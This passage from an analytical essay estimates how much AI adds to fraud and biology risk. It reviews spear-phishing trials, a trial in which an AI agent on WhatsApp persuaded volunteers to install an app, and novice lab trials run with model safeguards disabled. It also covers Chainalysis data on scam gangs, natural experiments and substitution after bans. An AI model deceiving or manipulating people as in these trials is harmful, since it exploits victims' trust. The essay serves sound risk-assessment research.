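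The expert needed seven minutes per email, or 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. In that time the software could have produced about 930 emails, at roughly three cents each, and got about 93 clicks. A criminal with plenty of targets and little time would therefore get nearly four times as many clicks by using the software, but one who wants to reach a particular finance director would do better without these models, because each of the expert's emails was more likely to be clicked (24% against about 10%).

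The 2.4 is less reliable than the size of the trial suggests, because the researchers could not assign everyone at random. Employees with no public information got only standard emails, since there was nothing to personalise. About 600 employees with public information also got standard emails, and roughly 5% of them clicked on the human-written one and 7% on the AI-written one. Among employees with public information, personalised AI emails were clicked about twice as often as the human-written standard email and 1.5 times as often as the AI-written one. These ratios are also rough, because each standard email got only 15 to 20 clicks from this group.

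BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, suggests that the true effect is larger because the models were simple, the staff knew a phishing exercise was coming, and they had already had security training. The first reason is a good one. The other two would lower clicks on every kind of email, but not necessarily the ratio between them. The human-written standard email closely resembled those in the university's earlier training, so staff may have found it unusually easy to spot, which would make the AI emails look more effective by comparison.

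Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that AI could match human experts. They divided 101 participants into four groups. Personalised emails got a click rate of 54% whether AI or human experts wrote them, and 56% when a human helped the AI, while arbitrary phishing emails got 12%. The click rate for AI emails was therefore 4.5 times the rate for arbitrary emails but the same as the rate for the experts' emails, so AI's measured effect again depends on the alternative. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates for AI and the experts could easily differ by 20 percentage points. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) is the journal version of the same trial, so it isn't evidence about 2026 models despite its date.

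An earlier study by Heiding's group, which Czybik and colleagues summarise, tested GPT-4 on 112 participants. AI-written emails had click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails that humans wrote using psychological techniques. Models may have caught up with experts in about a year, although two small studies are weak evidence of a trend.

### A week of conversation with a stranger

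Romance scams depend on long conversations, which a phishing trial doesn't test. Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with two strangers, without revealing that one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, ten (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

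The ratio of 2.5 is probably too high for real scams. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, whereas scammers can have months of practice, and many are trafficking victims who face violence if they miss their quotas. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app.

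### Beginners in a laboratory

The most careful trial of whether AI helps people do something they couldn't do before comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of virology-related tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

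Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.8, but with so few successes, the data are consistent with ratios from about 0.2 to 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

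A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users found AI less useful as the weeks went by.

AI made a much bigger difference when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.5. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed, repeats the 4.16 figure.

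| Trial | Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio | Models from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues, standard human email as comparison | Clicked | 10.0% | 4.1% | 2.4 | About the start of 2025 |
| Czybik and colleagues, personal human email as comparison | Clicked | 10.0% | 24.2% | 0.4 | About the start of 2025 |
| Heiding and colleagues, arbitrary phishing as comparison | Clicked | 54% | 12% | 4.5 | 2024 |
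| Heiding and colleagues, expert email as comparison | Clicked | 54% | 54% | 1.0 | 2024 |
| Gressel and colleagues | Installed an app | 46% | 18% | 2.5 | 2024 to early 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 | Mid-2025 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Correct answers | Over 17% | About 5% | About 3.5 | Early 2026 at the latest |

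### From volunteers to criminals

None of these ratios can go straight into the formula as r. The trials measured success per attempt at one step of a crime, while r covers the number of attempts and everything that happens up to the loss. Someone who clicks on a link may still notice that the website is fake, and a bank may stop the payment.

Criminals also choose their targets. According to Gressel and colleagues, romance scammers quickly drop people who have little money, reply slowly or keep expressing doubts. The trials included whoever worked at the university or volunteered. If AI mainly wins over sceptics whom a scammer would have dropped, it adds less to scammers' success in practice than in a trial. But if conversation with AI takes so little effort that gangs stop dropping people, it could add more.

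Later stages of a crime can also limit the benefit. In the scam compounds, workers who have won a victim's trust hand the victim over to senior staff, who extract the money. Suppose the workers hand over 100 victims a month and the senior staff can handle 120. If AI multiplies the handovers by 2.5, as in the WhatsApp trial, the gang has 250 victims ready but can rob only 120 of them, so r is 1.2 until the gang finds more senior staff. Sundriyal and colleagues found that 72% of users on the forum Dread joined discussions of only one stage of fraud, so a criminal who writes better messages with AI may also depend on somebody else to move the money.

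In the part of a scam that AI could most easily take over, it may replace workers without changing victims' losses much. Of the roughly 300 people in one division that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Insiders said the main obstacle to automating these jobs was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. If models become cheap enough that a gang replaces its workers with chatbots but steals the same amount, its profits rise while r stays at 1.

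Beginners face obstacles that a trial of written advice can't measure. Hughes and colleagues argue that people who take up hacking want friendship and a sense of belonging as much as knowledge. A chatbot that teaches hacking well may therefore produce fewer new criminals than one would expect from its technical ability.

But these trials may understate what AI adds, because most of the models in them were well over a year old by December 2026. When Czybik and colleagues briefly tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles of them than the small models had. So the 0.4 for personal phishing emails is probably too low for a criminal with a current model. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

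### Criminals who bought AI tools

*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to the US Senate, compares real criminals who use AI with those who don't, rather than relying on volunteers. Burns Koven works for Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency and could see which scam operations had paid Chinese vendors of face-swapping software and other AI tools. Those operations took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for the rest, and received nine times as many payments a day.

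If the 4.5-fold difference in takings were r, AI would have added 78% of what these operations stole. But large, well-organised gangs are more likely to buy AI tools. The same testimony describes scams that use phishing kits (ready-made fake websites) as 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk as 238 times more effective. A cheap kit surely doesn't multiply a gang's income by 688. Most of that difference must come from the kind of gang that buys a kit, and the same is probably true of much of the 4.5-fold difference for AI.

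The comparison group also includes AI users, because scammers who paid for AI by card or used a free chatbot count as having no AI link. This could make the effect look smaller than it is. Chainalysis could estimate r more accurately by following the same gangs before and after their first payment to an AI vendor, although a gang might buy the tools when it was expanding anyway.

Anthropic's risk scores don't measure how much harm AI added, because Guru and colleagues rate how much Claude helped the banned users without estimating what those users would have managed alone.

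### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes some people's access to AI, and researchers compare what happens before and after, ideally also comparing those people with a group that the event didn't affect. The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the obvious candidate. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for changes at that date on two websites: AbuseIPDB, which collects reports of internet addresses behind attacks, and Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

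Weekly reports to AbuseIPDB jumped by 1.12 million, or about 24% above the level expected from the earlier trend. Chainabuse reports jumped by 722 a week, about 76%, and then grew faster than before. If the jumps were read as estimates of r for all such crime, r would be about 1.2 from AbuseIPDB and 1.8 from Chainabuse.

These estimates are not convincing, because anything else that changed in late 2022 could have caused the jumps. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of Bitcoin in a further check, but a scandal of that size could have prompted people to report scams whatever the price. Their main models compare each website only with its own past, and they acknowledge that a control series (similar data that ChatGPT could not have affected) would help rule out other explanations.

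The timing is also odd, because criminals would have needed weeks or months to work ChatGPT into their methods, which should produce a gradual rise rather than an immediate jump. The faster growth in cryptocurrency reports fits that pattern better. On AbuseIPDB, however, the estimated effect shrank by 16,670 reports a week. By the end of the data, 11 months later, this decline would have removed about 70% of the initial jump of 1.12 million, although Luu and Samuel call it trivial by comparison. The decline is statistically uncertain, so the data can't show whether the effect lasted.

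Finally, these figures count reports, not losses. AbuseIPDB's reports cover everything from web scraping to serious attacks, and its users may have filed more of them because they had better detection software.

Research on legitimate work offers an example of a better design. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) uses Italy's ban on ChatGPT to compare programmers there with programmers in France and Austria, where ChatGPT remained available. The Italians became less likely to release new software. The comparison cancels out anything that affected all three countries equally.

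Using that design to study fraud would be difficult because the criminals who target a country often live elsewhere. An Italian ban, for example, doesn't restrict a scam compound in Myanmar. Scammers may also get around access restrictions where they live. In Gressel and colleagues' interviews, 30 of the 34 people who discussed AI said that workers were told to use ChatGPT through a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

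Comparing languages looks more promising. The same insiders said that AI let them write fluently to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. A researcher could compare fraud losses in a language that few scammers used to speak with losses in English. If losses doubled among Portuguese speakers and rose by half among English speakers over the same years, the extra growth would be a factor of 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33. This comparison would leave out whatever AI added in English, and it would need consistent loss figures from several countries. Translation software had also lowered the language barrier before ChatGPT arrived.

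No study of crime appears to have used languages or access restrictions in this way. No natural experiment yet gives a convincing value of r for any of the harms that banks, police or AI companies count.

### When a banned user goes elsewhere

When an AI company bans a criminal, it removes the harm its model added only if the criminal doesn't find a replacement. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts that were writing scam messages. Six hundred of the users move to a competitor, 300 download a model and run it at home, and 100 give up. The company counts 1,000 bans, and its records show the misuse has stopped. But only 10% of these users have stopped using AI for scams, and no company can now see the 300 who run a model at home.

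Burns Koven describes something similar among the vendors who sell tools and money-laundering services to scammers. After Telegram removed some accounts belonging to Huione, a large marketplace for such services, its vendors continued on other platforms with little interruption. This is only an analogy, because vendors who already advertise in several places can move more easily than a criminal who has built a routine around one chatbot. But replacements for a chatbot are easy to find too. The phishing emails that got clicks from one in ten university employees came from free models running on a single graphics processor of the kind people can rent.

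Replacements are not always as good, though. The scam compounds told their workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, which narrows their choice. Hughes and colleagues found that ways around the mainstream models' restrictions also tend to stop working quickly. A ban that delays a criminal by a week, or forces him to use a weaker model, prevents some harm even if he never stops.

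When a company decides whether to release or restrict a model, the relevant comparison is therefore often with another model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, run before Beam's release, that tested whether Beam gave beginners more help with planning a biological attack than the existing model Kimi K3 did. Reflection notes that the result was not statistically significant and that the trial included no laboratory work.

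This comparison suits a decision about one model, but it can hide the effect of AI as a whole. Suppose a gang would steal $100,000 without AI and $150,000 with any of five equally good models, each from a different company. Each company can correctly calculate that withdrawing its own model would prevent nothing, because the gang would switch to another. The five results add up to zero uplift, even though AI increased the victims' losses by $50,000.
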